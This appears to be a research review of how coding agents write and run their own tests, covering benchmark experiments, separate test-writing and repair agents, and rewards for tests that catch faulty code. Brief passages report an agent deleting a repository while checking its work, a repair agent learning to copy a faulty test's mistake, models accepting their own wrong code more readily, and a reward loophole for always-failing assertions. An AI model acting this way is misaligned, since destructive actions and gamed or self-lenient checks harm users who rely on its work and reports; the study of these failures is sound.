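When models wrote test files, they ran them an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed and 4.82 times on tasks they solved. Hard tasks tend to produce both more test runs and more failures, so this difference doesn't show that running tests causes failure.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, with these invented results:

| Tasks | Solved attempts | Test runs in each | Failed attempts | Test runs in each |
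|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Hard | 30 | 9 | 70 | 8 |
| All | 120 | 4.5 on average | 80 | 7.25 on average |

On both easy and hard tasks, solved attempts contain more test runs than failed ones. When the two groups are combined, solved attempts contain fewer, because most failures are on hard tasks, where the agent tests a lot whether or not it succeeds.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) found the same kind of reversal in the length of attempts by 19 agents. Each agent took 14% to 112% more steps when it failed than when it succeeded, a pattern that *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) had reported without controlling for difficulty. But when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the successful ones took more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6 for the unsuccessful ones. This result could partly reflect differences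 between agents, since stronger agents supply more of the successes and may work for longer.

They also found that agents that spent more of their steps running code and tests tended to solve more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.50. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' results, but the 19 agents range from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models may test more and also solve more for unrelated reasons. One agent spent 0.1% of its steps running code and tests and still solved 78% of the tasks.

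Comparing attempts by the same model at the same task removes both problems. CodeMidas did this and found a gap of 4.2 percentage points in favour of attempts with a self-check. Even then, how much an agent tests can depend on whether its code is correct. An agent that writes correct code immediately may need one test run, while an agent whose code has a bug has to rerun the test after each repair.

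Some test runs also add no information. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that failed eight times to start one set of tests because it kept using the wrong command. With the right command, all 31 tests passed. Other agents repeated tests because the output had been cut off, or reran them without having changed the code.

### Telling a model to test more or less

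Chen and colleagues used their other 2,000 attempts to change the amount of testing directly. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file per task, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any new test files or scripts. The table compares each model with its original attempts at the same 500 tasks.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks where it started or stopped writing tests as told | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
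|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant. Costs changed substantially for every model except Gemini. GPT-5.2 produced 19.8% more output tokens but solved no more tasks in total.

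The experiment doesn't establish that writing tests is useless. Kimi's 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and DeepSeek's from a loss of 5.8 to a gain of 2.2. Together, the two models failed 113 tasks they had solved before and solved 91 they had failed. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven.

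With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks it had failed with the original and failed 27 it had solved, so its total did not change. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so it is unclear how many of these results would have changed on a second run with the original prompt. Some of the original attempts also used a slightly different version of the harness.

On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it lost 49 solutions and gained 28, but this is weaker evidence that tests help than it appears. DeepSeek had written tests more often in its successful attempts, so choosing tasks where it first wrote a test also favours tasks it first solved. A second attempt would tend to do worse on those tasks even with the same prompt. On the tasks where it wrote no test either time, it gained 11 solutions and lost 3. The total for all 500 tasks avoids this selection bias.

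More importantly, a prompt changes how much a model tests without making it better at testing. A model told to write a test can still pick an input that its faulty code already handles. The models told not to write files could still run existing tests and one-line commands. Reinforcement training might change which inputs a model tries and how well it interprets the output, and the prompt experiment can't show whether that would help.

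### Taking execution away

Lin and colleagues went further and tried to stop agents from running any project code. They used the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 of SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the original benchmark. In the restricted condition, they told the agents not to run tests and did not install the projects' dependencies. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

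| Agent | Lite, restricted | Lite, free to run code | Verified, restricted | Verified, free to run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 64 | 64 | 67 |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 74 | 73 | 73 | 75 |

Running code raised the success rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points. Of the 400 pairs of attempts, 21 succeeded only with execution and 16 only without it. The rough 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 4.2, so a modest benefit remains possible. Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction not to run code, so Lin and colleagues repeated its Verified attempts with the test commands blocked in the harness. It solved 63 tasks, compared with 67 when it could run code, and used 62% fewer tokens.

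Tests can't improve a solution if they don't expose what is wrong with it. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that the agents failed in both conditions. When the agents tested their edited code on these tasks, at least one test run passed in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* similarly found that agents' own tests barely lower the chance of missing a requirement.

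These results may not apply to other kinds of work. If agents typically catch and repair about 30% of their wrong solutions, as those studied by Luo and colleagues did, then an agent that solves 67% of tasks would solve about 53% without those repairs, a loss of 14 points. Claude Code lost only four points without running code. The difference may be partly because Luo and colleagues used command-line tasks, where success often depends on the state of a machine, while a model can fix many GitHub issues by reading the code. Models may also remember parts of the published fixes for SWE-bench tasks, which would make testing less necessary.

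Lin and colleagues also tested a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and concluded that it did best with a single well-chosen test run. When told it had a budget of one run, it solved 14% of Lite and 17% of Verified, compared with 6% and 14% with no limit. But it still attempted about 13 test runs per task on Lite and 11 on Verified, roughly as many as without the limit, so the higher scores can't come from running fewer tests.

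### Making an agent check before it finishes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tried the opposite approach, prompting seven models to check their work at different points. They used about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts per task. The table shows the average change in percentage points for four of their 17 designs.

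| What the harness does | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for verification in its standing instructions | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| Asks the agent to run checks when it tries to finish | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| Rejects the agent's attempt to finish and tells it to continue | +4.0 | +5.3 |
| Has a second model review the changes against the task | +6.9 | +6.6 |

Prompted self-checks helped a little on average, but the effect varied widely between models. On Terminal-Bench, asking for checks at the end raised Qwen3.8-Max's score by 12.0 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7. Much of this variation could be noise, because there are so few tasks that one extra success moves a model's score by about one point.

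The gain from rejecting an agent's first attempt to finish may not come from checking either. In one version of this design, the agents typically took another 12 to 19 steps and changed files in at least 86% of cases, so they had more time to improve their code as well as another chance to test it. These designs raised costs by roughly half or more. Adding a separate reviewer raised costs by at most 25% on Terminal-Bench and by almost nothing on SWE-bench Verified, because the reviewer model was cheap.

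Extra checks can also break working solutions. On a task to set up a code repository that publishes web pages, Qwen3.7-Max deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which removed the script that published the pages. The agent tried to rebuild the setup but failed the task, which it had passed without the added instruction. ExecCritic also provides evidence that poor tests can do harm.

The reviewer's advantage suggests that the choice of tests matters more than the number of tests. In one task, MiniMax M2.5 had to write a pattern to find dates in a log file. It tested the pattern and declared the work finished. The reviewer tried a line where the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. The agent then fixed the pattern and passed the task.

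*Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) compared two versions of a system on SWE-bench Pro tasks. Both generated and ran tests, but one also made the model work out inputs and expected outputs before writing the tests. This added step raised the share of tasks solved from 61% to 68%.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would compare checked and unchecked copies of the same solution. Researchers could use Luo and colleagues' method to rebuild the agent's first complete solution in several copies. They could submit the first immediately, let the agent decide whether to check the second, require a check on the third, and supply the fourth with a test already known to be sound. The model, task and starting code would be the same for every copy, so task difficulty and earlier bugs could not explain a difference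 in results. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) does part of this by comparing successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task.

The experiment would need many attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference e at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs must be about

n = 7.84 × d ÷ e²

where d is the share of pairs in which one copy succeeds and the other fails. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, d was about 0.09 for the two commercial agents. At that rate, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes about 800 pairs. With Kimi's d of 0.20 in the prompt experiment, it takes about 1,700.

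Researchers would run the experiment on the same model before and after training, with the same saved solutions, to learn what training changes. If requiring a check leads the model to fix more wrong solutions after training, the model has become better at checking or repair. The copies with a sound test would help to separate the two, because there the model only has to make the repair. If required checks lead to no more fixes than before, but the model chooses to check more often, training has changed only how often the model checks.

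## When a model's test repeats the mistake in its code

A model that misreads a task while writing code may misread it the same way while writing the test. The incorrect code then passes the test, and the model stops. *ExecCritic* gives the example of a function that fails only when it receives an empty list. A model that overlooks this condition repairs the function for ordinary lists, tests it with an ordinary list, sees the test pass and submits. Writing more tests may not help, because the model is likely to leave the empty list out of those too.

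Something similar happened with issue 14765 in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The code had to raise an error whenever an argument called `real_apps` had the wrong type. An agent's first fix checked the type only if Python treated the value as true. Python treats an empty list as false, so it skipped the check. A second agent, which had not seen this fix, had written a test that called the code with an empty list and required an error. The first fix failed this test, so the first agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, and the new version passed.

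A misreading can also put the wrong expected result into a test. *CoSPlay* (2026) describes a test for an array problem. The test had a valid input but the wrong expected output, so the model's incorrect program passed and a correct one failed. The one-dimensional solver that Mehta and colleagues describe passed its check for the same reason.

Wrong expected outputs may mislead models more than easy inputs do. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), when models chose random inputs and correct solutions supplied the outputs, the models' programs scored up to 5% higher than on the real tests. They scored up to 40% higher when the models wrote both the inputs and the outputs. The two sets of tests used different inputs, so the outputs may not explain the whole gap.

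### How often the mistakes coincide

In one experiment in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5-mini wrote both a fix and a test for each of 433 GitHub issues. A test counted as valid if it failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference fix, the one that the project's own developers had made. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Valid test | Invalid test |
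|---|---|---|
| Correct fix | 233 | 34 |
| Wrong fix | 80 | 86 |

The agent got both the fix and the test wrong on 86 issues. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, that would have happened on about 46. In another 80 cases, the test was valid but too weak, so both the agent's wrong fix and the reference fix passed it.

Differences in issue difficulty could explain much of the excess. Suppose an agent gets 10% of fixes and 5% of tests wrong on the easier half of the issues, and 66% of fixes and 50% of tests wrong on the harder half. Even if errors in fixes and tests are unrelated within each half, the agent will get both wrong on about 17% of issues overall. That is close to the 20% observed and well above the 10% expected from the overall averages.

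In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected wrong solutions to short Python problems and had five models, most of them small, write tests for the problems. Each model wrote one set of tests in a conversation that already contained the wrong program, and another in a new conversation with only the task description. They ran both sets on the same wrong programs and counted a fault as caught if a test failed on the wrong program and passed on a correct one. Tests written from the description alone caught about 25% of the faults, while tests written after the code caught about 14%.

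The difference probably comes from the expected results. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behaviour less than tests written with the code in view, yet they caught more faults. So models that saw the code often chose an input that exposed the bug but recorded the wrong answer as the right one. Prompting the models to reason step by step, or to question their own tests, did not eliminate the difference. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned its tests, it wrote nearly twice as many as it did from the description alone but caught fewer faults.

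Even in a new conversation, the models missed three quarters of the faults, partly because Konstantinou and colleagues kept only the wrong program that was hardest to expose for each problem. A new conversation also can't remove an ambiguity in the task or the model's tendency to read it a certain way.

Stronger models with precise instructions may write correct code but still leave gaps in their tests. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services from detailed specifications, five times each. All 15 programs were correct, so there was no misreading for the tests to share. Yet the model's tests caught only 85.1% of 46 bugs planted in other copies of the services, while tests from the same model in a fresh context caught 95.4%. In the fresh context, the model had the advantage of extra computation and a chance to strengthen its tests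 after seeing the code, but even when it saw only the specification, its tests caught 90.6%.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* finds that agents' own tests do little to prevent missed requirements. Ten recent models completed 55,487 requests, one after another in the same projects. They failed the hidden tests on 8.3% of requests submitted after a passing local run and 8.6% of all requests, which implies a failure rate of about 9.1% for requests without a passing run. The comparison shows that the final passing run adds little, but it doesn't measure the benefit of earlier testing, since the models may have fixed other bugs before that run.

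### One agent for the test, another for the fix

The system in *ExecCritic* uses separate agents to write the test and the fix. Both start from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the open model that LEGO-RL's developers also trained.

The Test agent reads the issue and explores the buggy code without seeing any attempted fix. It submits a test, the exact command to run it and a short description of the behaviour tested. The description must include the plausible readings of the issue that the agent considered and rejected.

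The harness then runs the test on the buggy code and accepts the test only if it fails because of the code's behaviour. A failure caused by a missing package, for example, doesn't count. The Test agent has five tries to produce an acceptable test.

Meanwhile, the Repair agent writes a first fix from the issue alone. The harness runs the accepted test on this fix and returns the output but hides the test's source code. If the fix fails, the Repair agent has up to five rounds to revise it. It can't change the test, but it may submit a failing fix if it concludes that the test is wrong. Once a fix passes, the session ends and the official hidden tests grade the result. If the Test agent produced no acceptable test, the official tests grade the first fix.

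Requiring a test to fail on the buggy code removes tests that can't detect the bug, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining tests check for the right behaviour. In the page-count example, the buggy function correctly gives 2 pages for 20 results, so the harness would reject a test that checks only this. It would accept a test that correctly requires 3 pages for 25 results, but it would also accept one that wrongly requires 4, because the buggy code fails both.

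### Bad tests make the fixes worse

Separating the agents doesn't help if the tests are poor. The untrained Repair agent solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified without any generated test, 57.3% with tests from the untrained Test agent, and 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model. A correct first fix will fail a test that requires the wrong behaviour, and the Repair agent may then keep changing the fix until it passes the test but is no longer correct.

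*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* reports the same pattern for a different repair agent, which received tests from four systems. The paper classifies tests as rigorous, lax or misaligned. For the page counter, a rigorous test would require 3 pages for 25 results and 2 pages for 20, so it would reject the faulty fix that adds one. A lax test would check only 25 results and let that fix through. A misaligned test would reject the reference fix, for example by requiring 4 pages for 25 results.

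| Kind of test | Cases | Solved without the test | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

The benefit came entirely from the rigorous tests. On average across the rigorous and lax tests, a valid test added 4.3 points, while a misaligned one subtracted 3.6.

These two figures roughly predict the results in *ExecCritic*. The untrained Test agent wrote a valid test for 22.2% of issues, and GPT-5.6-sol did so for 87.8%. If all the remaining tests were misaligned, the expected changes would be −1.8 and +3.3 points, respectively. The observed changes were −3.9 and +4.1. The calculation is crude because the harness blocks some invalid tests, but both predictions have the right sign.

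Strong models can also benefit when a separate copy of the model writes the tests. GPT-5.6's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 81.5% to 85.7% when one copy wrote the tests and another wrote the fixes. On SWE-Bench Pro, the score rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%, although using the official tests as feedback raised it to 73.4%. Pro tasks typically have three fail-to-pass tests, while Verified tasks have one, so a generated test that targets a single behaviour may miss the others.

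Writing tests for a whole request seems to be much harder. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, four models wrote full test suites from specifications alone, and correct human-written code passed only 30% to 56% of these suites. Correct code fails a suite if even one test is wrong.

### Training the Test agent

The developers first trained the Test agent to imitate 5,000 test-writing sessions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They then used reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per issue and 16 issues per update. The reward depends on how the test treats the buggy code, the reference fix and up to eight other attempted fixes, which the official tests have already marked as correct or wrong:

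balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct fixes that pass + share of wrong fixes that fail)

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent submits no valid test | −0.2 |
| The buggy code passes, or the reference fix fails | 0 |
| The buggy code fails and the reference fix passes, with balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The same, with balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| The same, with balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

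Suppose one attempted fix for the page counter correctly rounds up and another wrongly adds one. A test that checks only the case of 25 results accepts both, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5 and its reward is 0.2. A test that also checks the case of 20 results accepts the first fix and rejects the second, so its reward is 1.0. The reward therefore favours more rigorous tests.

Balanced accuracy is more useful than plain accuracy when most of the attempted fixes are correct. If seven of eight are correct, a test that accepts every fix is right 87.5% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, balanced accuracy can't exceed 0.5 and the reward can't exceed 0.2. To discourage long sessions, any positive reward is halved for an attempt that takes over eight turns more than the shortest one.

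Before training, the agent wrote a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference fix for 22.2% of issues. Imitation raised this to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. More imitation probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since doubling the examples to 10,000 brought no further gain.

Reinforcement learning depended on the imitation stage, however. When the developers skipped that stage, the reward stayed low and erratic, probably because most attempts failed and left little to compare within each group of attempts. The choice of examples to imitate also mattered. An agent that imitated GPT-5.6-sol sessions without their written reasoning reached 35.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 36.2%. The DeepSeek sessions included the reasoning, but they also came from a different model, so the reasoning may not explain the difference.

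The trained agent saw only Python during this training. With one test-writing run per issue, it did about as well on Rust (66.7%) and C++ (58.3%), but much worse on C (26.1%) and Java (2.4%).

### Training the Repair agent

The developers trained the Repair agent separately, using feedback from one official fail-to-pass test per task. The agent was given the test's output but not its source code.

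| Final fix | Reward |
|---|---|
| It is missing or invalid, or changes the tests | 0 |
| It fails the selected test | 0.1 |
| It passes the selected test but fails the full official tests | 0.2 |
| It passes everything after a revision | 1.0 |
| It passes everything on the first attempt | 1.5 |

The larger reward for a first fix that works encourages the agent to write that fix carefully. Without the larger reward, first fixes solved 66.4% of tasks instead of 68.3%.

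The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified solved with each combination of agents, averaged over three repair runs.

| Source of the test | Untrained Repair agent | Trained Repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No generated test | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Untrained Test agent | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Trained Test agent | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| Official fail-to-pass tests | 69.4 | 77.6 |

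The two trained agents together solved 72.6%, while the trained Repair agent without generated tests solved 68.3%. Of the 11.4-point gain over the untrained Repair agent, 7.1 points came from better first fixes and 4.3 from the tests and the revisions that followed.

Training with the revision loop also seems to have improved how the agent uses feedback. The developers trained another Repair agent on the same kind of task without the loop. Its first fixes were about as good, at 68.7%, but tests from the trained Test agent raised its score by only 1.6 points, to 70.3%. The same tests added 4.3 points for the agent trained with the loop.

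The trained Repair agent did not learn to disregard bad tests. Tests from the untrained Test agent lowered its score by 3.7 points, almost as much as the 3.9 points for the untrained Repair agent. The trained agent could submit a fix that failed the test, but it had trained on official tests, which gave it little incentive to learn when to disregard one.

Two published sessions also suggest that the tests help correct more than misreadings. In one, the Repair agent's fix to a Django query feature called itself endlessly, and the test output revealed the loop. In the other, the agent had edited the wrong parser in Sphinx, a documentation tool, and the garbled output led it to the right one. In both cases, any check of the requested behaviour could have exposed the problem. The developers chose these sessions because the repairs succeeded, so the sessions don't show how often this happens.

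### What separation adds

*ExecCritic* does not equalise computation between the system with generated tests and the Repair agent alone. Writing a test can take up to 60 turns, and the attempts that entered revision used 13 more turns on average. Other uses of that extra computation, such as writing a second fix and choosing between the two, might have produced some of the 4.3-point gain.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* provides a better comparison for a related method, CoHarden, which uses a single agent. The agent must write a test before it edits the code. After it writes a fix, the system generates plausible but wrong variants of that fix. For up to five rounds, the agent tightens the test and revises the fix in response to variants that pass the test. CoHarden solved 69.4% of tasks, compared with 61.4% when the same agent wrote a test and fix together. With up to five rounds of ordinary self-revision,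 the agent solved 63.8%, so extra rounds alone explain only 2.4 points of the 8-point improvement.

The agent needed a test that was both strict and written before the fix. When the researchers had the agent write the test first but removed the later tightening, the share of valid tests rose from 72.7% to 82.6%, but the agent solved 61.0% of tasks, no more than before. When they kept the tightening but let the agent write the test and fix together, it solved 62.4%.

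Separate agents can still misread a task in the same way, particularly when they come from the same base model. *ExecCritic* doesn't report how often this happens. It also doesn't include a version in which one agent writes both the test and the fix under the same rules, so it can't show how much separating the two roles contributes.

Models sometimes judge their own code more leniently. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports that when three GPT models reviewed code without knowing who had written it, each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong solutions, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong solutions. They also accepted more of their own correct solutions, so they may find their own way of writing code more convincing, whether or not the code contains a mistake they would repeat.

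Using a different model to write the tests has so far brought little or no benefit. When Sion and April replaced the fresh copy of Claude with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5's tests caught 85.1% of the planted bugs, the same share as tests written by the model that wrote the services. They compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task. In *ExecCritic*, replacing the trained Qwen Test agent with GPT-5.6-sol raised the trained Repair agent's score by only 0.9 points, although GPT-5.6-sol wrote far more valid tests. A different and stronger model should probably have helped more if misreadings shared by the two Qwen agents were a major obstacle.

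The training method also depends on tasks that someone has already solved. The Test agent's reward requires a reference fix and other fixes that official tests have graded, and the Repair agent trains on official test results. The finished system needs none of these to work on a new issue, but developers can't train it this way on tasks that have no trusted solution.

When the developers trained the Repair agent with generated tests instead of official ones, the final score fell from 72.6% to 70.9%. A correct fix that failed a faulty generated test earned a reward of only 0.1, while a wrong fix that passed it earned 0.2. In those cases, the Repair agent learned to copy the test's mistake.

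## Rewarding tests that catch wrong code

Because an outcome reward grades only the final code, a rollout gets no extra reward for containing a good test. Several research groups have therefore added a second reward that depends on the quality of the tests. In the most informative of these experiments, the researchers also trained a copy of the model on the outcome reward alone. That copy improved more than half as much as the model trained with the full method at solving tasks, but only about a third as much at rejecting wrong code.

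### Audits that changed nothing

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, first asked an untrained agent to check its own work. They ran Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open model, on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. After the agent submitted a fix, the harness prompted it to assume the fix was wrong and look for a concrete reason. The agent had to work out the correct result from the issue text before looking at what the code returned, then run tests and try edge cases. It did up to three of these audits.

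Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. The agent solved 184 tasks (36.8%), while a separate procedure with one attempt per task and no audits solved 189 (37.8%) in less than a quarter of the steps. This comparison gives no sign that the audits helped. It doesn't show that they did harm either, because the procedures differ in other ways and a gap of five tasks could be chance.

Leaving the code alone is right when the fix is correct, but only about 37% of the fixes were correct. Even if every audit of a correct fix changed nothing, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the audits of wrong fixes must also have changed nothing.

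A stricter procedure worked better. The agent made up to eight attempts, and the harness ran its test for each attempt twice, once with the fix and once without it. A test that passed both times did not count, because it had never triggered the bug. This procedure solved 52.8% of tasks, compared with 46.8% for eight ordinary attempts, and used about half as many steps. When the harness skipped the run without the fix, the procedure solved 47.4%. Requiring a test that fails without the fix seems to have helped much more than telling the agent to be suspicious.

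### A reward for catching faulty variants

Mohsin and colleagues then trained the model in two stages on 230 of the tasks and tested it on the other 270. In the first stage, the model imitated 5,061 recorded sessions, with more weight on those that ended in a good fix, explored more of the code or took fewer steps. The second stage used reinforcement learning, and every rollout produced a fix and a test made up of assertions.

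To score the test, the harness collects wrong code that the test should catch. It makes eight altered versions of the model's fix, some by fixed rules, such as shifting a boundary, and some with a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8. An alteration doesn't always break the code, so the harness runs the grader on each version and keeps only those that the grader rejects. It then adds any fixes from other rollouts on the same task that the grader rejected.

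The harness then runs the model's test on all this wrong code. A variant counts as caught only if an assertion fails. A crash doesn't count, since otherwise a broken test would appear to catch everything. The model can see which variants its test missed and can revise its fix or test for up to three rounds, but it never sees the grader's tests or verdicts.

The reward combines four terms:

reward = 3 × correct + verification + 0.4 × edit + 0.2 × process

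verification = share of variants caught + 0.5 if all are caught − penalty

The first term is 3 if the grader accepts the fix and 0 otherwise. The last two terms are small bonuses for editing a plausible place in the code and for reproducing the failure before editing. The penalty is 0.5 for a false acceptance and 0.25 when the test fails a fix that the grader accepts.

With these weights, a correct fix earns at least 3 − 0.25 = 2.75 and a wrong one at most 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.1, so the model can't raise its reward by giving up a correct fix for a better test. But when all six rollouts on a task fail, the model can still learn from the quality of their tests.

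However, the penalty for rejecting good code looks too small. Under the formula, an assertion that always fails would catch every variant and earn 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 for verification on a correct fix, while a sound test that catches half the variants would earn only 0.5. Training did not push the model toward tests that always fail, since its tests accepted more correct fixes than before.

### Sharing credit among assertions

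One score for a whole test doesn't indicate which of its assertions were useful. Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, a method for training models to write short sets of tests, point out that the model then learns only that "this suite was good". Mohsin and colleagues therefore treat each caught variant as one unit of credit and divide it equally among the assertions that caught it. (They can also give some types of fault more weight.)

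In the page-count example, the correct function rounds up. Suppose the harness makes three faulty variants and the model's test has three assertions:

| Faulty variant | "20 results give 2 pages" | "21 results give 3 pages" | "25 results give 3 pages" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the remainder | misses it | catches it: ½ | catches it: ½ |
| Rounds to the nearest page | misses it | catches it: 1 | misses it |
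| Drops the remainder, then adds one | catches it: 1 | misses it | misses it |
| Total credit | 1 | 1½ | ½ |
| Share of credit | 33% | 50% | 17% |

The third assertion catches nothing that the second misses, so it gets the least credit. If the model added a fourth assertion that caught only the first variant, three assertions would split the unit of credit for that variant. Splitting credit this way rewards the model for writing assertions that each catch something different.

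During training, each assertion's tokens receive a bonus proportional to the assertion's share, added to the whole rollout's group-relative advantage. The bonus applies only when that advantage is positive and either the fix is correct or the test caught every variant.

Earlier methods gave all the credit to whichever test caught a fault first. *MIST-RL* (2026) rewards a test for faults that earlier tests missed and penalises it if it finds none. *Ockhamareto* uses a similar count but applies it to the tokens of each test. Under a first-to-catch rule, the third assertion in the table would get no credit, but it would get a full unit if it came before the second, whereas the order doesn't matter when credit is shared equally.

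Even with the older rule, crediting individual tests seems to work. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with *Ockhamareto* caught 49.9% of faulty variants with an average of 2.6 tests, while one trained with *MIST-RL* caught 31.3% with 4.67. *Ockhamareto* also rewards small sets of tests, so how credit is shared doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Before and after training

The table shows results on the 270 tasks that Mohsin and colleagues kept out of training. For the middle three rows, they ran each model's tests on the same set of correct and incorrect repairs, so a model could not score better by writing code that was easier to judge.

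| Measure | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in one attempt (pass@1) | 31.9% | 35.2% | 43.0% |
| Incorrect repairs that the tests reject | 70.0% | 73.0% | 87.4% |
| Correct repairs that the tests accept | 68.0% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Accepted repairs that are correct (precision) | 23.5% | 26.8% | 41.7% |
| Assertions in the median test | 0 | 0 | 11 |

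The tests' precision is low even after training because correct repairs were rare, apparently about one in ten. At that rate, out of 1,000 repairs, the trained model's tests would accept 80 of the 100 correct ones and about 113 of the 900 wrong ones, so 41% of the accepted repairs would be correct. An agent that relied on these tests to choose among mostly wrong repairs would still choose a wrong one more than half the time.

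The median test had no assertions before reinforcement learning, so it could print values or crash but not reject a wrong answer. Some of the gain may come from learning to write assertions at all, which many stronger models already do in at least some of their tests.

The trained model did best on faults like those in its training. It rejected 91.0% of variants made with familiar rules, 84.0% of those made with new rules and 79.0% of those written by a model not used in training. It also rejected 74.0% of ordinary wrong repairs written by independent systems, whereas after imitation training it had rejected 62.0%. The 74.0% figure is probably the best guide to how the tests would perform in use.

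Better tests also improved the final result when the code writer stayed the same. When the untrained model wrote the fixes, using the trained model's tests instead of its own raised the share of tasks solved from 31.9% to 36.5%. Using the trained model only to write the fixes raised the share to 38.5%, and using it for both raised it to 43.0%.

Imitation made the reinforcement learning more effective. The same reward raised pass@1 by 7.8 points after imitation, but by only 4.0 when applied directly to the untrained model. Mohsin and colleagues think this is because the imitation stage taught the model to vary its attempts, which made each group more likely to contain both successes and failures.

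### What the outcome reward taught by itself

For comparison, Mohsin and colleagues trained another copy of the model with an ordinary outcome reward, given only for correct code. It started from the same imitation stage and had the same tasks, number of updates and number of rollouts. The last column shows how much of the full method's gain this copy achieved.

| Measure | After imitation | Outcome reward only | Full reward | Part of the gain from outcome reward |
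|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in one attempt | 35.2% | 39.6% | 43.0% | 56% |
| Solved at least once in eight attempts | 51.1% | 56.7% | 60.7% | 58% |
| Incorrect repairs rejected | 73.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% | 35% |
| Correct repairs accepted | 72.0% | 74.0% | 80.0% | 25% |
| Precision | 26.8% | 28.5% | 41.7% | 11% |

The outcome reward improved the tests. The model rejected more wrong repairs and also accepted slightly more correct ones, so it had not just become stricter. This supports Mehta and colleagues' argument that rewarding working code indirectly rewards the tests that helped produce it. It is better evidence than a count of test runs because it measures whether the tests gave correct results on code the model had not written.

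The effect was much smaller than that of rewarding tests directly. This is expected, because an outcome reward reinforces a good test only when the test changes whether the final code is correct.

How much smaller depends on the measure, and the rejection and precision figures are slightly inconsistent. With the outcome reward, the changes in the third and fourth rows should have raised precision by four or five points on a fixed set of repairs, but it rose by only 1.7, possibly because the two measures don't cover exactly the same cases. "About a third" is therefore the more favourable estimate of how much the outcome reward taught the model about judging code.

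The comparison also isn't perfectly even. The full method spends extra computation on making and running faulty variants, and it lets the model revise its work in response to the variants its tests miss. When Mohsin and colleagues removed those revision rounds, pass@1 fell from 43.0% to 40.0%, close to the outcome-only result, but precision stayed at 40.1%. So the revision rounds might explain most of the difference in solving tasks, but not the difference in test quality.

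Three intermediate versions help to show what each part of the test reward added:

| Reward | Pass@1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Outcome and verification score | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| The same, with assertion credit spread evenly | 41.5% | 38.0% |
| The same, with assertion credit assigned at random | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| The same, with credit for the assertions that caught faults (full reward) | 43.0% | 41.7% |

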